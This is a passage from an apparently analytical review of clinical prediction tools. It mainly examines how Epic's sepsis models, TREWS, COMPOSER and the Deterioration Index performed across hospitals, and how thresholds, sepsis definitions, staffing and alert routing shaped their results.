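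The low alert rate and short warning time depend partly on how often staff opened patients' charts, an effect that a test on stored scores would have missed. The alert appeared only when someone opened the chart after the score had reached 6, so a nurse who opened it an hour after that saw the warning an hour late.

The live alerts also make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis and could also have raised the score. Ostermayer and colleagues think that their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, differed from those Epic used to develop the model, and that this probably affected the results. That is possible, but they don't report accuracy for each group, so readers can't test this explanation from the study's results.

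### The pooled result

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. For the five tools with at least two studies, they compared the pooled AUROC with Epic's own figure.

| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
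| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The sepsis estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Its 11 "sites" provide less evidence than 11 separate sites would, because nine are the hospitals in Lyons's study and the other two are both the University of Michigan, in overlapping periods. The review included only peer-reviewed papers that reported an AUROC, so it excluded the Colorado, North Carolina and Houston results.

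The prediction interval for the next hospital, calculated from the 11 results, runs from about 0.50 to 0.79. A hospital similar to those in the review could get anything from a useless model to one within Epic's range. Patel and colleagues report that chance does not explain 99.7% of the variation between the results. With hundreds of thousands of patients, chance differences are tiny, so this percentage will be close to 100 whenever hospitals differ at all. The width of the prediction interval is therefore more informative.

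The deterioration model predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Hospitals record clear times for both events, which leaves researchers and Epic less to disagree about, and the pooled result almost matched Epic's. This supports the idea that disagreement over the definition of sepsis hurt the sepsis model's results. But even with a clear outcome, the deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one study.

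The end-of-life model also predicts death, but it fell well short of Epic's figure. Its AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.73 in two studies that included only cancer patients, and 0.82 in a third that included older adults in general. It is harder to rank patients who are all seriously ill than to pick out the sick ones from a mixed group. Lyons and colleagues gave the same explanation for the sepsis model's poor results at hospitals with sicker patients.

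### Patients, workflow or the definition of sepsis

The definition of sepsis and the choice of scores to count probably explain much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Defining sepsis by billing codes gave an AUROC of 0.73 in Colorado, and counting every score until discharge gave 0.87 at Michigan. But these choices can't easily explain why one team, using the same method at two hospitals, found an AUROC of 0.54 at one and 0.72 at the other.

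| Result | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Michigan, AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.47 before any sign of treatment | Workflow, in part: the model relied on clinicians' orders, but also had less data |
| North Carolina, 19.7% of cases flagged before clinicians acted | Workflow: staff usually acted before the score reached the threshold |
| Nine hospitals, worst results where patients were sickest | Patients, though mainly because of two hospitals |
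| Four health systems, 0.65 to 0.84 | Patients or workflow; the study can't separate them |
| Michigan's 0.63 against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 | The definition of sepsis, patients or workflow; the comparison can't separate them |
| Colorado, 0.73 and late scores | Partly workflow for the delay; the accuracy result can't separate the causes |
| Houston, low sensitivity and no median warning | Patients, alert display or the effect of live alerts; the study can't separate them |

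Kamran and colleagues showed that the model relied on doctors' orders at one hospital, but nobody has shown that differences in ordering caused its performance to vary between hospitals. A researcher could test this by comparing hospitals with similar patients but different ordering habits, such as one that orders a lactate test for every feverish patient and one that waits for other signs. If the model did equally well at both, differences in ordering would matter less than supporters of local testing think.

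Supporters of central testing can fairly say that Epic's original test was a poor example of their approach, since it covered three organisations and defined sepsis by billing codes. A study like Lyons's, done before the model went on sale, would have revealed its low average performance and the wide variation between hospitals. But only a hospital with unusually sick patients could have used that study to guess how the model would perform on its own patients.

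Weak accuracy also doesn't show whether the alert helped patients. MetroHealth reports that patients got antibiotics sooner in its own study. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) found fewer sepsis deaths after one hospital introduced the alert, but describes its before-and-after comparison as hypothesis-generating.

Epic's later changes address all three explanations. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared.

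## What changed when the sepsis alert was retrained at each hospital

If version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model did badly because its fixed weights suited some hospitals better than others, fitting the model to each hospital's own data should make its performance more consistent across hospitals. Epic makes roughly this claim for version 2. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a company spokesperson describes version 2's "built-in localization capabilities" as a response to the variation between sites. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025.

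Retraining a sepsis alert locally is more limited than it sounds. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how this was done at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. Epic chose the type of model, its inputs and the settings that control how it learns. The health system matched each input to a field in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. Retraining fits the model to how these hospitals recorded and delivered care in the past, but it doesn't make laboratory results arrive sooner or sick patients easier to tell apart. The nine hospitals also shared one model, so it was trained for the health system as a whole and not for each hospital.

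### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, each with its own retrained model. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals. MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay. The researchers used the same definition of sepsis everywhere and compared the sites at the score threshold that caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

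| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. Whether it also made the sites more alike depends on how one measures the gap. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four systems and version 2's from 0.82 to 0.92, so the difference between the best and worst sites fell from 0.19 to 0.10. AUROC is the share of patient pairs, one with sepsis and one without, that the model ranks correctly. Version 1 misranked 16% of pairs at its best site and 35% at its worst, and version 2 misranked 8%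 and 18%. The error rate roughly halved, but the worst site's was still more than twice the best site's.

As with Sepsis Watch in Ohio, the highest AUROC didn't come with the highest PPV. Oregon's PPV is higher than MetroHealth's because sepsis is more than three times as common there. Michigan has more sepsis than MetroHealth but the lowest PPV of the four, because its model flags 17% of patients without sepsis, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

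Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at spotting sepsis that patients have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. The two health systems where most cases began in the emergency department have the highest AUROCs, which fits this explanation. Wong and colleagues also suspect that the complex patients at large academic hospitals are harder to rank by risk. The two explanations are hard to separate with only four health systems, because Michigan and Oregon have both the complex patients and a larger share of cases that develop in hospital.

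### A threshold copied from another hospital

A hospital that has just retrained version 2 could miss cases or interrupt staff too often if it borrows another hospital's threshold. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so if it copied Emory's 37, it would catch fewer, perhaps far fewer. Staff would see few false alarms and might think the system was working well. If Emory copied Michigan's 14, the system would catch more cases but interrupt staff much more often, though they would at least notice the problem.

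Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 has the same weakness. It is too high to catch 60% of cases at Michigan and lower than necessary at the other three. In the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, where nobody had retrained the model, a threshold of 25 happened to catch 62% of cases.

Results from Mass General Brigham illustrate how much the choice of threshold can matter. A score of 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms, catching 82% of cases with a PPV of 11.4%. A higher threshold, which caught 60% of cases, had a PPV of 20%. By these figures, for every 1,000 visits, the lower threshold would flag about 212 patients, 24 of them septic, and the higher one about 88, 18 of them septic. The lower threshold would therefore find about six more cases but would require evaluating about 124 more patients. Some hospitals would accept the extra evaluations,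 but others wouldn't have the staff to do them.

Even a single health system may need more than one threshold. Among patients whom Mass General Brigham admitted from the emergency department, the best balance came at a threshold of 18, twice the overall figure, and 36% of these patients still reached it. A hospital can't apply that threshold to this group on arrival because it doesn't yet know whom it will admit. But it could use a higher threshold on the wards than in the emergency department if its alert system allows this.

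The score also shouldn't be read as a percentage risk. The Mass General Brigham study found that, when read this way, the scores differed from the observed sepsis rates by about 5 percentage points on average, a large error when only 2.9% of visits involve sepsis. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%, so even a patient with a very high score probably didn't have sepsis.

### Sepsis that begins before the blood count is back

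Workflow affects version 2 most clearly through Epic's rule that discards scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Epic found that those scores varied too much. As a result, a patient who meets the criteria for sepsis 40 minutes after arriving, while the blood sample is still in the laboratory, has no usable score before that point.

Wong and colleagues excluded these patients from their accuracy figures. The 60% sensitivity at each site therefore applies only to the cases that remained. If the excluded cases count as missed, the four systems no longer have the same sensitivity.

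| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded by the rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity among the remaining cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity among all cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Neither lowering the threshold nor retraining would help the excluded patients, because the model lacks the information at the time. The researchers point to differences in how consistently health systems can draw and run a blood count within an hour, which depends on workflow, patient numbers and laboratory access.

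A high exclusion rate can reflect fast treatment as well as a slow laboratory. Whether the rule excludes a patient depends on when the blood count arrives and when the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. The criteria require a culture and antibiotics, so a department that treats suspected sepsis quickly will have more patients who meet them in the first hour than one that waits. Some of Michigan's excluded patients may have had excellent care, to which an alert would have added little. A hospital can find the cause by checking when staff drew the blood, when the result came back and when treatment began. If the blood test is causing the delay, the hospital could draw samples at triage. Either way, it should keep screening patients by hand during the first hour.

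The rule explains little of the difference in AUROC. MetroHealth lost twice the share of its cases that Emory did, yet still had the better AUROC. Comparing AUROC alone would therefore have missed a problem that affected almost a third of Michigan's sepsis cases.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Mass General Brigham ran its retrained model in silent mode from March to August 2024, covering 198,494 visits. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, which the model was built to predict, is common in research. The federal government uses SEP-1 to judge hospitals' sepsis care. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across the population.

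| Definition | What sets the time of onset | Share of visits | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | A culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

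The choice of definition changed the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the gap between the four health systems. Two hospitals with equally good models and similar patients could therefore report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 because they used different definitions.

This is a reason for hospitals to agree on a definition of sepsis before comparing results, and for a buyer to ask which definition a vendor used. The choice of definition doesn't explain the differences Wong and colleagues found, because they applied Sepsis-3 at all four systems.

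The type of patient is a better explanation. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours of each score was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The software, training data and definition of sepsis were the same in all three. Like Epic's end-of-life model, version 2 did worse among patients who were all seriously ill.

About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from there, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Much of the model's apparent performance therefore came from separating people well enough to go home from people who needed a bed, which emergency doctors already do. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar drop with age in the version that nobody had retrained, from an AUROC of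 about 0.86 for younger patients to 0.75 for those over 69.

By contrast, the type of hospital made little difference at Mass General Brigham. The AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two smallest. This makes it less likely that the model does worse at academic hospitals in general. It may have done worse at Michigan and Oregon because fewer patients there left within a few hours. The typical visit lasted 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth, 0.9 at Michigan and 1.25 in Oregon. If that is the reason, retraining can't remove the difference, because it comes from which patients each hospital counts.

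### How many alerts for each case

Length of visit doesn't fully explain the gap, though. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUROCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.85, but the gap between best and worst stayed at 0.10.

At the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the number of alerts per true case depended heavily on how soon sepsis had to follow an alert for the alert to count as correct.

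| Sepsis counted if it began | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| At any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

These figures count scores rather than patients. With a new score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays above the threshold for three hours adds 12 alerts. No hospital would send a nurse to the bedside for each one. Muting repeats reduces the total, but the researchers found that most of the remaining alerts were still false. The bottom row is more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the upper rows are more relevant to one that wants an alert to send someone to the bedside immediately.

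Mass General Brigham's AUROC for single predictions was 0.84 with an eight-hour window, far above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found. Retraining may explain some of the difference, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning the model to their hospitals would have helped. But they also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay.

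The hour-by-hour comparison is a harder test than pooling all the predictions. At the hospitals studied, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. Scores were also highest early on, with 13.6% of predictions reaching the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. If researchers pooled all the predictions, even a useless model that gave every new arrival the same high score and everyone else the same low one would look better than chance, because new arrivals are at higher risk. In the hour-by-hour comparison, that model would get exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

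A nurse looking after a whole ward has to choose between new and longer-staying patients, which favours pooling. But the nurse already knows who has just arrived and needs help telling the new arrivals apart, which favours the other method. A hospital that tests version 2 should therefore report both figures, along with the number of different patients its staff would have to see on each shift.

### How much of the improvement came from retraining

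The comparison at the four health systems measures the combined effect of local training and Epic's redesign of the model. Wong and colleagues say they can't judge how version 2 would have performed without local training, because every site had retrained its model before launch.

The Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues partly fills this gap because it used the general version. That version's AUROC of 0.86 for whole stays is mid-range among the four retrained models and not far below Mass General Brigham's 0.89, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the redesign. The comparison is rough because the hospitals differ and Tuttle and colleagues used a simpler bedside score to identify organ dysfunction. A well-designed model can sometimes work well at a new hospital without retraining, as Sepsis Watch did in Ohio.

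A hospital could answer the question by running the general and retrained versions side by side in silent mode. A group of hospitals could also swap models, for instance by running Emory's version at Michigan. If Emory's model did as well there as Michigan's own, local training would have added little. Both experiments would use data the hospitals already collect.

The redesign seems to have removed much of version 1's reliance on doctors' orders. When Wong and colleagues counted only version 2's scores before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, compared with 0.15 for version 1 in Kamran and colleagues' similar test at Michigan. In the cases version 2 caught, the typical lead time before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

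The results of the Mass General Brigham study are less clear. Excluding scores after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The researchers nevertheless conclude that performance before treatment did not degrade significantly. They may have had reason to discount the lactate result, since another measure of accuracy rose at the same time, which could mean the cut-off changed the mix of patients being compared. The lower AUROC still leaves some doubt about how well the model detects sepsis before a doctor suspects it.

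Staff were already receiving the alerts, as in Houston. The alerts may have prompted some of the orders that classify a patient as septic, which would have made the four-system results too favourable. Wong and colleagues argue that this effect was probably small, because all four systems had used version 1's alerts before and their sepsis rates didn't change after the switch. The two silent studies support this argument, because their AUROCs for whole stays fall within the same range even though no doctor saw the scores.

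None of these studies measured whether patients lived longer or spent less time in hospital. Wong and colleagues also began collecting data immediately after each launch, so their results can't show how long a retrained model stays accurate. At Mass General Brigham, weekly checks found no decline over about six months.

Treating the four systems and Mass General Brigham as a random sample of five gives a prediction interval of about 0.75 to 1 for the AUROC of version 2 at the next health system. The interval for version 1 was 0.50 to 0.79. A health system considering version 2 can be fairly confident that the model will rank its patients usefully, at least if the buyer resembles the large systems in these studies. The health system still can't predict its own threshold or the share of its sepsis cases that will begin before the blood count arrives, but it can find out both in a silent run.

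## Whether staffing and integration change what a tool achieves

A more accurate alert doesn't guarantee that patients get treatment sooner. Wong and colleagues report that four health systems changed nothing else in the workflow when they moved to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. To find out how much the workflow matters, researchers would have to keep the model and change who receives the alert, what that person may do about it, or how many people are on duty. Very few have done so. Few studies measure any effect on care at all. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies went beyond diagnostic accuracy.

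### Faster antibiotics from a model with a poor record

In 2019, MetroHealth, the safety-net system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in its main emergency department (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis*). The alert used version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. The lead researcher's slides for a hospital association (Tarabichi, 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*) describe the same type of model and amount of training data as version 1, and version 2 did not come out until 2022.

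MetroHealth spent about two years on the project. A committee of emergency doctors, pharmacists, infection specialists and informatics staff first ran the model silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, it flagged fewer than 12 patients a day, and 53.6% of its alerts came before the patient had received antibiotics. The committee then trained staff, agreed on a standard response to sepsis and gave the department's pharmacists a role in it. These changes applied to every patient with sepsis, including those who would later be in the trial's control group.

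During the trial, the last digit of a patient's internal ID determined whether staff saw an alert when the score crossed the threshold. For half of the digits, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and the pharmacist got a notification. For the other half, the computer recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

| | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
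|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to antibiotics, median | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Alert to antibiotic order, median | 1.4 hours | 0.6 hours | 0.043 |
| Order to first dose, median | 0.7 hours | 0.4 hours | 0.001 |
| Days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Died within 28 days | 9.9% | 6.0% | 0.077 |

About 70% of patients in each group received antibiotics, so the alert seems to have sped up treatment without causing more of it.

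The time from order to first dose is the trial's best evidence about staffing. The model plays no further part once a doctor has ordered the drug, so the shorter wait probably came from pharmacists who already knew that a patient might need it. But everyone in the alert group got both the flag and the pharmacist, so the trial can't show what either would have done alone.

It was also a small trial in one department. The difference in deaths could be chance, and the gain of 1.6 days looks large for antibiotics that arrived 40 minutes sooner, especially since the two measures were only weakly correlated (−0.18). The same doctors and nurses treated both groups, so if the flags made them quicker to think of sepsis in everyone, the trial understated the benefit.

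The model may not have been very inaccurate in this setting, so we can't conclude that good staffing made up for poor accuracy. In the silent run, it predicted death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with a suspected infection, with a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4%. These figures aren't comparable with Michigan's 33% sensitivity, which was for detecting sepsis across hospital stays. Tarabichi gives the narrower setting and the different outcome as two reasons why MetroHealth's results differ from others'. The reason he emphasizes most is that the trial measured what the alert added to doctors' own judgement, while the accuracy studies scored the model alone.

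*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, reports that the sepsis model in a trial at a Thai teaching hospital had an AUROC of 0.93, well above anything Epic has claimed for version 1. The alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. MetroHealth's alert saved about 40 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two trials enrolled different kinds of patients. The Thai hospital was also already so quick that even a perfect model could have saved its typical patient 40 minutes only if treatment began within about 10 minutes.

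### Clinicians who answered and clinicians who did not

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, and introduced it at five hospitals in and around Baltimore and Washington from 2018. All five used the same model, but each had its own threshold, set to catch 80% of past sepsis cases. TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name and doesn't interrupt anyone. A clinician who opens it sees why TREWS flagged the patient and records whether they think the patient has sepsis.

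*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with TREWS users, reports that clinicians evaluated 53% of the 31,591 alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026.

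The five hospitals had 9,805 patients with sepsis over two years. TREWS flagged 8,033 of them (82%), and clinicians confirmed sepsis in the tool for 5,388. Even with a fairly sensitive model and an unusually high response rate, only 55% of cases were both flagged and confirmed in the tool. Some of the other patients will have had good treatment anyway, because clinicians could act without filling in the form.

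The Hopkins team then compared how quickly antibiotics were ordered for 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert. When a clinician evaluated the alert within three hours, the order came 1.12 hours sooner than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between patients. When the clinician also confirmed sepsis, the order came 1.85 hours sooner than in all other cases. The second comparison is close to circular, because a doctor who confirms sepsis has just decided that the patient has it and would probably have ordered antibiotics promptly even without the alert. The first comparison is fairer, but a doctor who is already worried about a patient is also more likely to open the alert.

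The same records show how the response to one model varied with working conditions:

- Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than those on the wards to evaluate an alert within three hours. So were clinicians who had used the tool recently, compared with those who hadn't.
- Clinicians were slower to evaluate alerts on units that had received many in the previous 24 hours.
- Among patients who did have sepsis, clinicians more often dismissed alerts that came in the evening or at night.

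Nobody assigned these conditions at random, and patients who arrive at night differ from those who arrive in the morning. But the model was the same throughout, so these results are better evidence about workflow than a comparison between TREWS and another product would be. Managers can also act on them, since a hospital can add a nurse to the evening shift more easily than it can improve a vendor's model.

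In a separate study, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, describes this result to customers as patients being 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on alerts in time, according to Healthcare Dive.

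The commentary calls this study a trial, but every patient in it had an alert, and the study grouped them by what the clinician did next. It therefore measures the benefit of prompt agreement with an alert and can't show the benefit of having TREWS. The patients may also have differed between groups. In the Hopkins records, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who lacked the usual symptoms or were acutely very ill, and both kinds of patient might well have done worse whatever the clinician clicked. The researchers adjusted for severity, but they could adjust only for what was in the record.

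The commentary suggests that involving nurses and intensive care doctors in the design was a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's model, though it acknowledges that the two also differ in training data, prediction target and institutional support. Involving clinicians can change the model's output as well as how staff use it. At one hospital, clinicians' feedback led the developers to hold back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably made the alerts more believable but delayed some of them. Comparing the two products therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from clinicians' trust and how much from the change in alerts.

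TREWS has since spread to other health systems, including Cleveland Clinic, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Suchi Saria, who led its development and runs Bayesian Health, argues in NEJM AI's *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* that a strong result on past data is only a starting point, and that workflow, adoption and monitoring decide whether a tool reaches patients. Saria and Johns Hopkins both stand to gain financially from TREWS, so independent results from the newer sites would be more useful than further analyses of the original five sites.

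### Deaths before and after an alert

The University of California, San Diego, compared patients with sepsis before and after it launched its own sepsis model, COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) covers 6,217 patients at two emergency departments. From December 2022, nurses saw an alert in the patient's record with the main reasons for it and chose a response, such as notifying the doctor. Over the next five months, sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

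The study had no comparison hospital that went without the alert. Its baseline began in January 2021 and included several waves of COVID-19, while the five months after the launch were mostly free of them. The researchers used a statistical model to allow for such trends, but five months is a short time to establish one. Some of the researchers had founded a company to sell this kind of software. The team has since added a language model that reads clinical notes when COMPOSER is uncertain, which changes the accuracy but does not answer the question about workflow.

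Another problem with before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts is that an alert can change who counts as having sepsis. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert. Overall mortality was 14%. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients, of whom 14 die, and a new alert leads doctors to diagnose 20 milder cases they would once have treated as ordinary infections. If all 20 survive, mortality falls from 14% to 11.7%, even though the same 14 people have died. That is a relative drop of 17%, almost as large as the pooled effect. The alerts may still have saved lives, and some of the pooled studies were probably better protected against this problem than others. But the risk is a good reason to prefer a design like MetroHealth's, where the computer selected patients in the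 same way for both groups.

### Sending the alert to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey connected a prediction model, the Epic Deterioration Index, directly to its hospitals' rapid response teams, which include critical care specialists. The model recalculates every 15 minutes, and its accuracy in outside tests has been close to Epic's own figure.

Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that a committee at the system's main hospital checked how often the alerts fired and for whom, and adjusted them because there were too many. The committee set the highest category at scores of 60 and above and decided to notify the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor. After this pilot, the other ten hospitals quickly adopted the arrangement.

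Nahass and colleagues (2026) compared 23,132 high-risk patients at the 11 hospitals before and after the change. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

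The odds of death fell by 24% in the unadjusted figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for measured differences between the patients. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared, which implies that patients in the later group were somewhat less ill to begin with. Unmeasured differences could account for more of the improvement. For example, nurses who know that the score matters may take vital signs more often, which makes a patient who is briefly unwell more likely to have a score of 60 recorded and join the high-risk group.

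The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, odds 18% lower would mean about 3.3 fewer deaths, and about 12 more stays had a rapid response call. If the additional calls produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them saved a life, which seems too many. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier calls for the 25.3% of patients who would have had one anyway. But the health system trained its staff and added alerts in the record at the same time, and the researchers attribute the result to the combination. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". That may be right, but every hospital in the study got both the algorithm and the changes around it, so their effects can't be separated.

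*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* provides much stronger evidence about the same model, though from fewer patients. It covers four general medicine units at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022, where an alert prompted the nurse and the physician to assess the patient together. The researchers used regression discontinuity, comparing patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are about equally ill, but only the first triggers the alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert and the response to it.

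The rate of escalations in care (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients just above the threshold. The confidence interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very large or close to nothing. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients, with scores far above it, might benefit more or less.

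The same software was associated with more rapid response calls in New Jersey and fewer at the academic hospital. The New Jersey project aimed to increase calls, whereas the academic hospital would have considered an increase a failure, because the nurse and physician were supposed to deal with the problem before anyone needed to call the team. Although the hospitals and their patients also differed, this is some of the clearest evidence that the surrounding service affects what a model does. A buyer therefore can't interpret "fewer escalations" or "more calls" without knowing who received the alert.

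Epic's Deterioration Index is less accurate than some other early-warning scores. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) ran six such scores on the same ward patients at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Epic's index had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the best commercial score and 0.83 for the National Early Warning Score, a free points system that nurses can add up by hand. RWJBarnabas might therefore have done as well by connecting the free score to its rapid response team, or better by connecting the more accurate commercial one. Nobody has tested either option there, and both tests would be informative.

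Changing only the route of an alert at one hospital would be even more informative. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a close example, covering ten years at a private hospital in Joinville, Brazil. The median time from triage to diagnosis was over 19 hours at first, 12 hours 40 minutes when staff searched for cases by hand, and 2 hours 10 minutes once the computer alerted the hospital's telephone service. The computer alerts changed both how the hospital detected sepsis and whom it told. Diagnosis sped up again after the alerts were switched to nurses' own phones, which mainly changed the route, but the whole series covers only 637 patients.

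### Eye clinics in Thailand and chest scans in England

Outside sepsis, the best-known case of an accurate tool having problems in use is Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand had few eye specialists, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for grading. Results took up to ten weeks, while Google's model could grade a picture in minutes. On past Thai images, the model had found 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders.

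Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Much of the difficulty began with the eye photographs, which need a dark room so that the pupil widens. Only two clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken completely. In the first six months, the model did not grade 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because they fell short of its quality standard. This frustrated nurses, because some of the rejected images looked readable to them.

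The clinics also had to upload each image. Slow connections lengthened the queues, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. The study's rules sent patients with ungradable images to an eye specialist, which could mean a day off work and a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part.

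None of this shows up in an accuracy figure calculated on images that the model agreed to grade. Suppose 100 patients have serious disease and the model rejects the images of 21 of them. With a sensitivity of 97%, it will identify about 77. The other 21 depend on whether they make the journey to the specialist. (The clinics' actual rejection rate among patients with disease is unknown, and could be higher, because cataracts and other eye problems also spoil photographs.)

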